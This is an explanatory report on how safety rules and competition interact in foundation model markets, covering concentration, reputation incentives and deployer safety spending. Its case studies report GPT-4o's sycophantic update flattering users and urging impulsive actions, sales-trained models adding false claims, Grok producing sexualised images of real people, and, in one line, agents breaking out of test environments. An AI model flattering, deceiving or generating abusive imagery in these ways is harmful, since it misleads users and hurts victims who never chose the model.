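# Safety regulation and competition in foundation model markets: how each affects the other

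## What foundation model markets are and how safety rules and competition meet in them

A foundation model is a large AI model that one firm trains on broad data and that many other firms and people then adapt to their own uses. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The firms that train them compete for subscribers, business customers and the computing power to train the next model. Governments have begun to write rules on how safe these models must be, and the rules and the competition affect each other. If a law requires testing before release, the testing costs money that a newcomer may not have, so the law changes who can compete. Competition also changes how much testing a firm does when no law requires any.

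Reliability is how consistently a model gives accurate output and does what it is asked. Safety is how well it avoids harming its users or anyone else, whether through bad medical advice or a catastrophe. A buyer may notice an unreliable model within a week, but some safety failures hurt people who never bought anything. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than the buyer and the seller.

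### The supply chain

The supply chain for foundation models begins with chips. Training takes very large numbers of specialised processors, called AI accelerators, which few firms can make. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the chain layer by layer and found that a single firm supplies about 86% of these accelerators. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory. Cloud companies house the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, and three of them hold 63% of that market.

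The developer, the firm that trains the foundation model, rents or owns this computing power. A deployer then builds a product or service, such as a contract-drafting tool for lawyers, on another firm's model. Deployers often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for one purpose. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, give the example of a healthcare provider that adapts a general model with treatment records it already holds. The safety of what reaches the patient then depends on both the developer and the healthcare provider.

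Several companies work at more than one point in the chain. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains Gemini and builds its models into Gmail. Other companies are tied by contract. For example, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider as of 2023. A US Federal Trade Commission staff study, FTC (2025), examined partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers.

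### Why size and an early start help

Developers incur most of the cost of a foundation model before they have any customers. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and that cost is the same however many people use the model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $10 a year on serving each user. With 100 million users, its average cost is $20 per user. A rival with the same training costs but only 10 million users has an average cost of $110. If the two models are equally good, the rival cannot match the leader's price without losing money.

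Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm could serve more cheaply than several. They add that demand may be large enough to support more than one firm, and they expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier. The tendency towards monopoly also weakens as serving costs make up more of the total, because the leader then gains less from spreading its training costs over more use. Serving AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, takes far more computation per task than serving a chatbot, according to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

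Besides size, a firm can have a first-mover advantage, which is the extra market share it keeps because it released first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace this advantage to several mechanisms. Users' prompts and corrections are training data, so a model with more users can improve faster and attract still more. Switching costs discourage users from leaving once an assistant has learned their habits or their company has built it into its software. A developer can also use its best unreleased model to help develop the next one, so the leading firm can do research faster than its rivals.

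The strength of these effects is open to dispute. Choi and colleagues themselves cite the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage fades where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon levels off. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) goes further and concedes that late movers often do better than early ones because they can copy what worked. This matters because a firm that gains little by being first has little reason to rush a model past its safety tests.

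### How concentrated the market is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. Ten firms with 10% each give an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. US agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

By Akimitsu's count, the model layer falls well short of that. Based on usage on 20 July 2026, the index was 1,149, about what nine equal-sized firms would produce, and the largest provider had a 19% share. The shares come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Akimitsu calls the figure a snapshot of one platform. It probably also makes the market look more competitive than it is, because people who use a routing service can already switch models easily.

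Other counts give quite different results. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed business use in mid-2025 and put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed large firms for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56% around the end of 2025. OpenAI's lead is larger among consumers. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. Adding the squares of only the published shares gives a lower bound for the index in each case.

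| What is counted | Source | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Business usage, mid-2025 | Menlo Ventures | 32% | at least 2,130 |
| Large firms' spending, around end of 2025 | a16z | 56% | at least 3,130 |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | EconoTimes | 81% | at least 6,560 |

Even the consumer figure is uncertain. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported a much lower count in June. But a share just under half would still add almost 2,500 points to the index alone. The claim that the model layer is unconcentrated therefore rests heavily on the OpenRouter data, and anyone who relies on that claim should first identify the customers a proposed rule is meant to protect.

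A market leader can lose ground even when the index is high. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. It also found that a model stays among the best available for its price for only a few months. *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for CCIA, a technology trade association, presents similar evidence as a sign of effective competition. The OECD is more cautious and expects the risks from scarce chips, the market power of cloud providers and vertical integration to grow. These figures suggest that the first-mover advantage is weak among business customers, who compare models and use several, and stronger among consumers.

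Open-weight models account for part of the turnover. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Chinese open-weight models made up about 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026. Open-weight models push prices down and let a deployer enter the market without depending on one supplier, though the deployer still needs chips and somewhere to obtain the model. Competition authorities are watching both chip supply and model distribution. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

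### Four links between rules and competition

Safety rules can affect how much people trust AI products. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents, such as agents breaking out of test environments, have damaged that trust. A minimum safety standard, which a model must meet before anyone may legally sell or use it, might restore some of that trust. This is a real gain only if people's trust matches how safe and reliable the models are. A weak standard with official backing could increase buyers' trust without making them any safer.

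Rules also affect which firms can enter the market. Many duties impose a fixed compliance cost, which is the same whatever the firm's size. In the example above, a testing duty that costs each developer $50 million adds 50 cents per user for the large one and $5 for the small one. Vipra and Korinek suspect that established firms know this, and note that Google and OpenAI were asking for regulation in 2023. A standard can also help an entrant if buyers would otherwise have no reason to believe an unknown firm's promises.

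The remaining links are effects of competition on safety, including how much firms spend on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because customers want products that work. It makes an exception for catastrophic risks, which are so rare and uncertain that preventing them wins few sales. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, is more optimistic, arguing that the pressure to release new models has pushed firms to build better tools for making them behave as intended. The two positions are compatible if these tools mainly fix faults that customers notice.

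The other is about timing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, links timing to costs, because where training is expensive and serving extra users is cheap, a developer that can take the lead by testing less thoroughly has a strong incentive to do so. If all developers do this, the result is a race to the bottom, in which rivalry leads firms to release models earlier or less safely than they would if they decided together. Choi and colleagues show in a formal model that rivalry can also delay release.

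Less competition does not reliably mean more safety either. Vipra and Korinek reason that a dominant firm has more time for safety work and bears more of the damage if its technology fails. But it also earns monopoly profits, which it can use to build more powerful and possibly more dangerous models sooner, and it has more money to lobby against rules.

### What "market fairness" can mean

People who call a rule fair or unfair to the market may mean different things. One meaning is an equal chance to enter, so that a capable newcomer can get chips, data and customers. Another is that competitors bear equal burdens. Vipra and Korinek extend this to AI and the humans it competes with, and say that the same discrimination law should apply to a hiring decision whether a person or a model makes it. A third is honest dealing with buyers, which requires sellers to tell them what the product cannot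 do.

These aims can conflict. Exempting small developers from a testing duty makes it easier for them to enter the market, but it makes burdens unequal and may leave their customers less informed. Identical duties can also burden developers very unequally. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) observes that open developers can hardly monitor or prohibit what others do with a published model, so a duty to answer for downstream use may be impossible for them to meet but only expensive for a closed rival. A complaint about fairness is hard to assess until the person making it says which of these aims is at stake.

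### How the question arose

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of foundation models in May 2023 and reported that September. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* lists accountability for outputs, access to key inputs, diversity of business models, choice, flexibility to switch, fair dealing and transparency. The CMA used "fair dealing" to mean no anti-competitive tying, bundling or self-preferencing, which is narrower than honesty towards buyers. The review treated false and misleading output as a consumer protection matter. It did not cover online safety and security, copyright or data protection.

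The CMA's follow-up, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), confirmed a set of principles. It also named three dangers, all concerning market power: firms could restrict access to critical inputs, powerful incumbents could distort customers' choice, and partnerships could extend existing market power.

Vipra and Korinek linked safety regulation and competition in a paper published in the same month as the CMA's first report. Where a few firms dominate, they argued, customers cannot easily switch away from a poor product, so regulators should set quality standards for the most capable models, including standards for safety and reliability. They also argued that antitrust authorities should keep the market open to challengers. Their argument is strongest where concentration is high and switching is hard. The figures above suggest that this describes consumer chatbots better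 than business use. Harm to people who are not customers needs a separate argument, since customers have little reason to switch because of harm they do not suffer.

In May 2026 Choi and colleagues wrote that several national authorities had published reports on competition in foundation models, but none had systematically examined how competition and safety interact. They suggest that authorities may see safety as outside their remit, or may care more about lowering entry barriers in an international race. No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to one is a pair of public remarks from September, reported in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The headline gives the European official's view, and a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they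 were a problem. The CMA's March 2026 guidance on AI agents, summarised in Linklaters' *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, discusses reliability but treats it as a matter of consumer law.

### The order of the judgement

Anyone judging a proposed rule, or a market without one, should first ask whether buyers can see the harm, because customers can penalise developers only for harm they notice. The next question is how competition alone would affect safety spending, release dates and the risks that all developers share. Those predictions can then be checked against what developers actually do. If competition leaves a gap in safety, the next questions are what existing rules require and of which firms, and whether a new duty should bind the developer, the deployer or both. The duty must be defined before anyone can estimate what it would cost entrants and whether the trust it creates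 would be warranted. The last question is how far rivals may cooperate on safety, since an agreement among them might achieve some of what the rule would but might also hide a cartel.

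## Whether buyers can see unsafe or unreliable models and punish them

Customers can stop paying for a model they are unhappy with, and that threat can keep developers careful. It works only if customers find out about the fault, care about it and have an alternative. Failures differ a great deal on these points, so it helps to sort them by whether users notice the harm and whether they suffer it themselves.

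Visible errors are failures that a user notices in ordinary use, such as a wrong answer to a question the user can check, or a program that will not run. Hidden faults also harm the user but are hard for the user to detect. A summary of a contract may omit an important clause, generated code may work well but let an attacker in, and a flattering assistant may encourage someone to put their savings into a bad business. Other failures harm people who never chose the model, such as the victims of a fraud or a cyberattack, or, in a catastrophe, a large part of the public. The user may not mind this harm, and a fraudster will be satisfied with a model that helps a scam succeed.

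The same fault can be visible to one buyer and hidden from another. A bank's security team can test generated code for security flaws before using it. A hobbyist will probably learn of a flaw only when somebody exploits it, and may never connect it with the model. Anyone who says that the market will punish unsafe models should therefore specify which faults and which buyers they mean.

### What a careless developer stands to lose

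Klein and Leffler (1981) give the standard economic account of reputation in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, where they asked when repeat business alone can make a seller keep its promises. They concluded that the price must be far enough above the costs the seller could recover by quitting. The seller then has future profits to lose, and it keeps its promises if those profits are worth more than the gain from cheating.

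Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Sellers in these markets are tempted to cut quality because they can profit until buyers notice. A price premium on good products removes this temptation and repays sellers for the cost of building a reputation.

A small calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose a developer can skip some testing and save an amount *s* once. With probability *q* its customers find out, and the developer then loses its margin *m*, the profit it makes each period, in every later period. If the interest rate per period is *r*, the value today of that lost profit is

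m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + … = m/r.

The expected loss is *q* times this, so the developer keeps up its quality only if

s ≤ qm/r.

Suppose *s* is 10 and *r* is 0.1. If customers discover skipped testing half the time, a margin of 2 is enough to deter it. If they discover it one time in twenty, the margin has to be 20. A developer with a margin of 5 would therefore test for a fault that customers discover half the time but not for one they discover one time in twenty, even if both tests cost the same.

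Competition changes this calculation in two opposing ways. It lowers *m*, because rivals force prices down, and a developer with a smaller margin has less to lose. But it also gives unhappy customers somewhere to go. Let *k* be the share of the margin that disappears when customers find out, so that the condition becomes s ≤ qkm/r, and keep *q* at 0.5. A sheltered developer with a margin of 8 whose customers mostly stay (*k* = 0.2) expects to lose 8 by cheating, less than the 10 it saves, so it cheats. If the entry of rivals cuts the margin to 4 and lets most customers leave (*k* = 0.8), the expected loss rises to 16 and the developer stops cheating. If a price war then cuts the margin to 2, the expected loss falls back to 8 and the developer cheats again.

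A rule that makes switching easier, for instance by letting users take their chat history with them, helps buyers punish developers of unsafe or unreliable models. It will usually lower profit margins too, so its net effect on quality depends on which change is larger.

The reputation argument depends on the profit a developer expects later, so present losses do not defeat it. Money already spent on training is also irrelevant, because the developer cannot get it back by behaving badly. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, cites analyses suggesting that current models do not earn back the combined cost of developing and running them. But it also cites investor documents in which Anthropic expects to make a profit in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030.

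Rapid turnover is a bigger problem. The OECD found that a model stays among the best for its price for only a few months, which suggests that developers may lose customers however careful they are. In the example, a 10% chance each period of losing the whole margin for reasons unrelated to care raises the margin needed at *q* = 0.5 from 2 to about 4.4. A developer whose reputation carries over from one model to the next has more to protect than one that depends on a single release.

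Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that even when reputation works, sellers who choose their quality only once choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it, because reputation rewards good quality only after a delay. If buyers cannot judge quality at all, careful sellers may even be driven out of the market.

### Visible errors

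Competition should work best against errors that users notice. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that good firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. AI consumers do switch products. Hale reported that they were increasingly choosing Gemini as ChatGPT's share fell in June 2026, although a change in market share does not show whether errors caused it.

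*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) showed that better technology can leave users worse off when several providers compete for them, even if users always recognise a correct answer. In its simplest example, three providers answer a yes-or-no question. The right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for 40%, and the providers cannot tell these users apart. A single model would be most accurate if it always answered "yes", and would be wrong 40% of the time. With three competitors, two answer "yes" and split the 60%, while the third answers "no" and takes the 40%. Every user finds a provider that is right for them, so the error across the market is zero.

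Now suppose better models can divide users into two equal groups. In one group 60% need "no", and in the other 80% need "yes". A single model's error falls from 40% to 30%, the average of 40% and 20%. In the first group the three providers still offer both answers. In the second they all answer "yes", because a provider that switched to "no" would win only 20% of the group instead of a third. No provider then gives the right answer to the 20% who need "no". They make up a tenth of all users, so the error across the market rises from zero to 10%.

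In this model, a minority gets a correct answer only if it is larger than one provider's equal share of users. With two providers that share is 50%, so neither serves the minority, and better models always help users. With six providers the share is about 17%, so one of them gains by serving the 20% minority. Jagadeesan and colleagues also found cases where better models gave users worse results in simulations of competing image classifiers.

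The result is more about which users the models serve well than about careless providers. It assumes that users choose the provider that is right for them, which is easier with restaurant recommendations than with diagnoses. Still, it gives regulators a reason to check whether several models fail the same people before they conclude from average accuracy that the market serves users well.

### Hidden faults and the buyers who look for them

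Business customers have more reason than consumers to look for hidden faults, and are better able to find them. Based on dozens of interviews and desk research, CNAS expects established firms to demand safer AI than individuals do, because these firms must satisfy regulators, have IT departments that monitor what they install, and have reputations to protect. CNAS suggests that if businesses become the most profitable customers, developers may compete to show that their models are reliable.

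Buyers who want a safe model may not be able to pick one. For each major release, developers publish a model card describing the model's abilities and test results. CNAS found that these cards follow no common format and seem to be written mainly for technical readers, so a firm choosing between two products can hardly use them to compare the risks for its own purpose. Outside evaluators also write mostly for researchers. Some firms may therefore buy riskier AI than they intended, and others may buy none. The CNAS paper cites US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18% of businesses used AI for any function. That figure is consistent with widespread caution but has many other possible causes.

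This evidence covers what businesses say they want, but their purchases are harder to interpret. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI has lost market share among these customers, which shows that they do switch, but the estimates do not separate safety from price or coding ability as reasons for switching.

Consumers are less able to protect themselves. CNAS points to older online services, whose users cared little about how companies handled their data and seldom studied the terms and conditions. Users also like some faults that they don't recognise as faults. They may rate a model that agrees with them above one that corrects them, and a developer that trains on those ratings will then get a model that agrees more.

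### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

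OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

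Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' doubts. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had led it to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

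This episode gives some support to both sides of the reputation argument. Customers favoured the more flattering model before release, so a developer that cared only about user ratings would have had no reason to stop. But OpenAI reversed the change within days once the flattery became obvious, though a smaller shift in the same direction might have gone unnoticed. The rollback came too quickly to show whether users would have left. OpenAI then promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good.

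### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly what happens when developers train models to win an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with different personas, who each said which version they preferred and why.

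El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second variant, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. They then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on 1,024 new items per job, and used GPT-4o to check each message against its source for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

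| Job | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model's sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, but the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou also tested the pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

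The increases are large in proportion but mostly small in absolute terms. The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers. The most important limitation is that the simulated shoppers saw only the pitches and never received the product, so they could not discover that the case was not silicone and switch sellers. In the reputation formula, *q* was zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence about markets where buyers never learn the truth, but much weaker evidence about markets where they do.

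Theorists have also found conditions under which competition among biased models helps the user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes that no provider shares the user's goals, but that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to them. The user can then do about as well by consulting several models as by consulting one perfectly aligned model. Roughly, if one assistant favours expensive treatments and another favours cheap ones, a patient who hears both can learn what an unbiased adviser would say. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, if the models can treat each user differently.

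Competition does not correct a hidden fault if all providers' models share it. If every developer trains on user approval, their models will still be sycophantic on average, and a user who asks a second assistant will get the same bad advice. Personalisation may not help either, given what OpenAI observed about memory and sycophancy. An authority that wants to rely on competition to correct a hidden fault should first find out whether rival models make different mistakes.

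### Harm to people who are not customers

The clearest recent test of whether customers punish harm to outsiders involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it published the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

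These images were public and heavily covered in the news, so users almost certainly knew about the problem, but they did not leave in large numbers. Sherwood News found that Grok rose from 44th place in Apple's app store on the day after Christmas to 4th during the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Apptopia that put Grok's US share at 14% in December and 17.8% in January. That gain of 3.8 points compares with an average of 1.1 points a month over the previous eleven months.

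EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* reports that, by the company's own count, monthly users of Grok's features also rose 31%, from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later. X grew by only about 6% over the same period, from 520 million to 550 million users, according to Social Media Today, so X's growth does not fully explain Grok's.

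This doesn't prove that the scandal attracted customers, because Grok was already growing fast and some people may have left while more arrived. But downloads surged just as the news broke (Kantrowitz, 2026), and some customers plainly wanted fewer limits, so a safeguard makes the product worse for them. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that sexual uses, including lawful ones, made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The headline of *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) quotes a complaint about Grok to the US Federal Trade Commission.

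Pressure came instead from governments in Europe and India, which announced investigations, and from three US senators, who asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying users and said it had blocked sexualised images of real people. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images Grok made on X around the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing, and that the figure was below 10% by mid-January. The safeguards improved most on X, where the public could see the output, while Grok's separate app and website could still produce far more explicit pictures.

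The legal costs may prove larger than any loss of customers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of the Grok images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). By comparison, subscriptions to Grok and X brought in about $365 million in 2025 (Chowdhry, *SpaceX*). SpaceX also told investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the inquiries (The Star, 2026, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*).

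Liability is slow, however. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle asked whether the EU needed more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. A developer that gives little weight to a distant and uncertain penalty may still find it profitable to release first.

The Grok images had identifiable victims and an obvious source, but a cyberattack may leave no trace of the model used in planning it, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. Models that have no customers may also cause harm. CNAS warns that companies may invest less in safeguards for models they use only internally, since outsiders never see them. Governments are the buyers most likely to care about harm to the public, and they can write safety requirements into their contracts, but they may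 also press developers to loosen safeguards for military or police work.

Insurance premiums could in principle help buyers judge these risks, because a careful developer's product should cost less to insure. But CNAS found that some large insurers are excluding AI from general liability policies because they cannot measure the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against auditable standards. Insurers could then use the results to set premiums, which a business could compare even if it cannot interpret a model card.

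## How competition among firms that build on models changes spending on safety

Businesses that build products on foundation models, known as deployers, often bear the losses when the models fail. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses goodwill or pays a fine, even if the fault lies in a model it bought from someone else. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from this example and calculates how much developers and deployers spend on preventing such accidents. In this analysis, competition among deployers makes each of them spend more on safety than would be best for them as a group, but it also reduces the sales and profits that make safety worth paying for.

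### How the model works

One developer serves *m* competing deployers. They act in four steps, and everyone looks ahead to the later ones.

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which improves the model for every deployer.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and prices settle where customers buy all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition.

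Safety training here means collecting or generating examples of good behaviour and training the model on them. Accidents that training could prevent cost a deployer b/E^β for each unit it sells, where *E* is the effective amount of safety training and β, the learning exponent, determines how quickly these costs fall as *E* grows. If β is 1, doubling *E* halves them. A deployer's own examples count in full because they come from its own business. The developer's examples are more general, so *n* of them count only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 100 examples from the developer count as much as 10 from the deployer.

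In the basic version, the developer does not pay for accidents, but it still gains from preventing them because its fees give it a share of what each deployer gains from using the model rather than going without it. If safer behaviour makes the model worth $10 more to each of five deployers, and the developer has half the bargaining power, its subscription fees rise by $25 in total.

### What each deployer aims for

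Each deployer has a target for the total effective training behind its product:

K = (βbA/c)^(1/(1+β)).

Here *c* is the cost of one unit of the deployer's own training, and *A* is the profit the deployer gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit. If the developer's training falls short of *K*, the deployer adds the difference. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Rivalry affects the target through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, and its rivals then sell less at lower prices. Let *g* measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for close substitutes. With *g* at 0.8 and two deployers, 40% of what one gains from lower costs comes out of the other's profit. With five deployers the share is 73%. Firms maximizing their joint profit would ignore gains that they merely take from each other, so a competing deployer's incentive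 exceeds the joint-profit incentive by the ratio

(2 + g(m − 2))/(2 − g).

The ratio is 1.67 for two deployers and 3.67 for five. If β is 1, the target grows with the square root of the incentive, so two deployers each aim for about 1.3 times the joint-profit benchmark, and five each aim for about 1.9 times. If the products are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and deployers spend nothing extra.

More rivals do not necessarily make products safer. Each of five deployers sells 46% less than each of two, so it gains less from preventing accidents across its sales. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with *g* at 0.8 and β at 1, and sets each deployer's target to 100 when there are two. The last column shows the level that maximizes "market welfare", the sum of all profits and what consumers gain from buying.

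| Deployers | Each deployer's target | Joint-profit benchmark | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |

Preventable accidents therefore cost about 25% more per sale with five deployers than with two. Whether competition helps safety depends on what it is compared with. If the five agreed to spend only what maximized their joint profit, the target would fall from 80 to 42, but if three left the market, the remaining two would raise it to 100. Competition can also intensify when products become more alike. With two deployers, greater similarity lowers the target until *g* reaches two thirds and raises it after that.

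### Why the developer may do too little

Training by the developer can save money because every deployer benefits from the same work. But the developer receives only part of the saving, so it trains too little. With a subscription, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would maximize joint profit, as long as the deployers still do some themselves. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has chosen how much to do.

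In that case, the deployers make up the shortfall and the finished products still reach *K*, so no safety is lost. But money is wasted, because several firms pay for work that one could have done for all of them. Charging fees per token, the unit of text that a model processes, weakens the developer's incentive further because it raises the cost of every sale. With five deployers and *g* at 0.8, these fees cut the developer's share of the saving from 50% to about 35%.

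The developer's incentive to train its model for safety grows with the number of deployers it serves. With enough deployers, it does so much safety training that they stop adding safety work of their own, and from then on products become safer as more deployers enter. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few rivals enter and rise once there are many. At that stage, the developer can even invest more in safety than the joint-profit benchmark, because each deployer will pay to avoid falling behind the others.

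### Floors, audits, fines and subsidies

A minimum safety standard for the finished product has no effect if it is below the deployers' target. If five deployers aim for 80, a floor of 60 changes nothing and a floor of 100 raises safety to 100. The developer never responds by training less, so Tsoy finds no case in which a floor backfires. Weak floors can backfire in another model with different assumptions about costs and bargaining.

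Strict safety floors can still drive firms away. Suppose that using AI is worth $100,000 a year to a deployer before the costs of accidents and safety training, and that accidents cost it $400,000 divided by the number of units of training. Each unit costs $1,000, and the developer's contribution to safety is negligible. Without a floor, the deployer buys 20 units, loses another $20,000 to accidents and gains $60,000. A floor of 40 units cuts the gain to $50,000, and a floor of 80 cuts it to $15,000. At 100 units the deployer would lose $4,000, so it stops using AI. The developer receives a share of the deployer's gain as its fee, so its income also falls, and it leaves the market if fees no longer cover its own safety training.

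Regulators could audit the developer's model instead. Suppose the developer contributes the equivalent of 30 units of safety training and each deployer adds 50 to reach its target of 80. If an audit makes the developer contribute 50, the deployers cut their own training to 30 and the product is as safe as before. The rule reduces duplicate work, which usually raises profits and market welfare, but it makes products safer only if it requires more than 80 from the developer. Whether an upstream audit reduces accidents therefore depends on how much safety work deployers already do.

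Fines for accidents that training can prevent raise the preventable cost, *b*. When β is 1, quadrupling *b* doubles the target but lowers everyone's profits. If training cannot prevent the accidents, the fines act like a tax on sales and weaken the incentive to invest. Tsoy finds the same two effects when the law places new liability on the developer. Moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on.

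The response to liability may be less regular where users can choose when to rely on a tool. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) considers a doctor using AI that performs worse for a disadvantaged group. The doctor uses it too much for these patients when liability is low and too little when liability is moderate. High liability can bring back overuse because it also changes how the developer designs the tool.

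Subsidies avoid the loss of profit but cost public money. A subsidy raises total safety only if it goes to deployers while they still do some training, or to the developer once it does all the training. Paying the developer in the earlier stage can still reduce duplication, and Tsoy suggests taxing the firms that benefit to cover part of the cost.

### Where the assumptions matter

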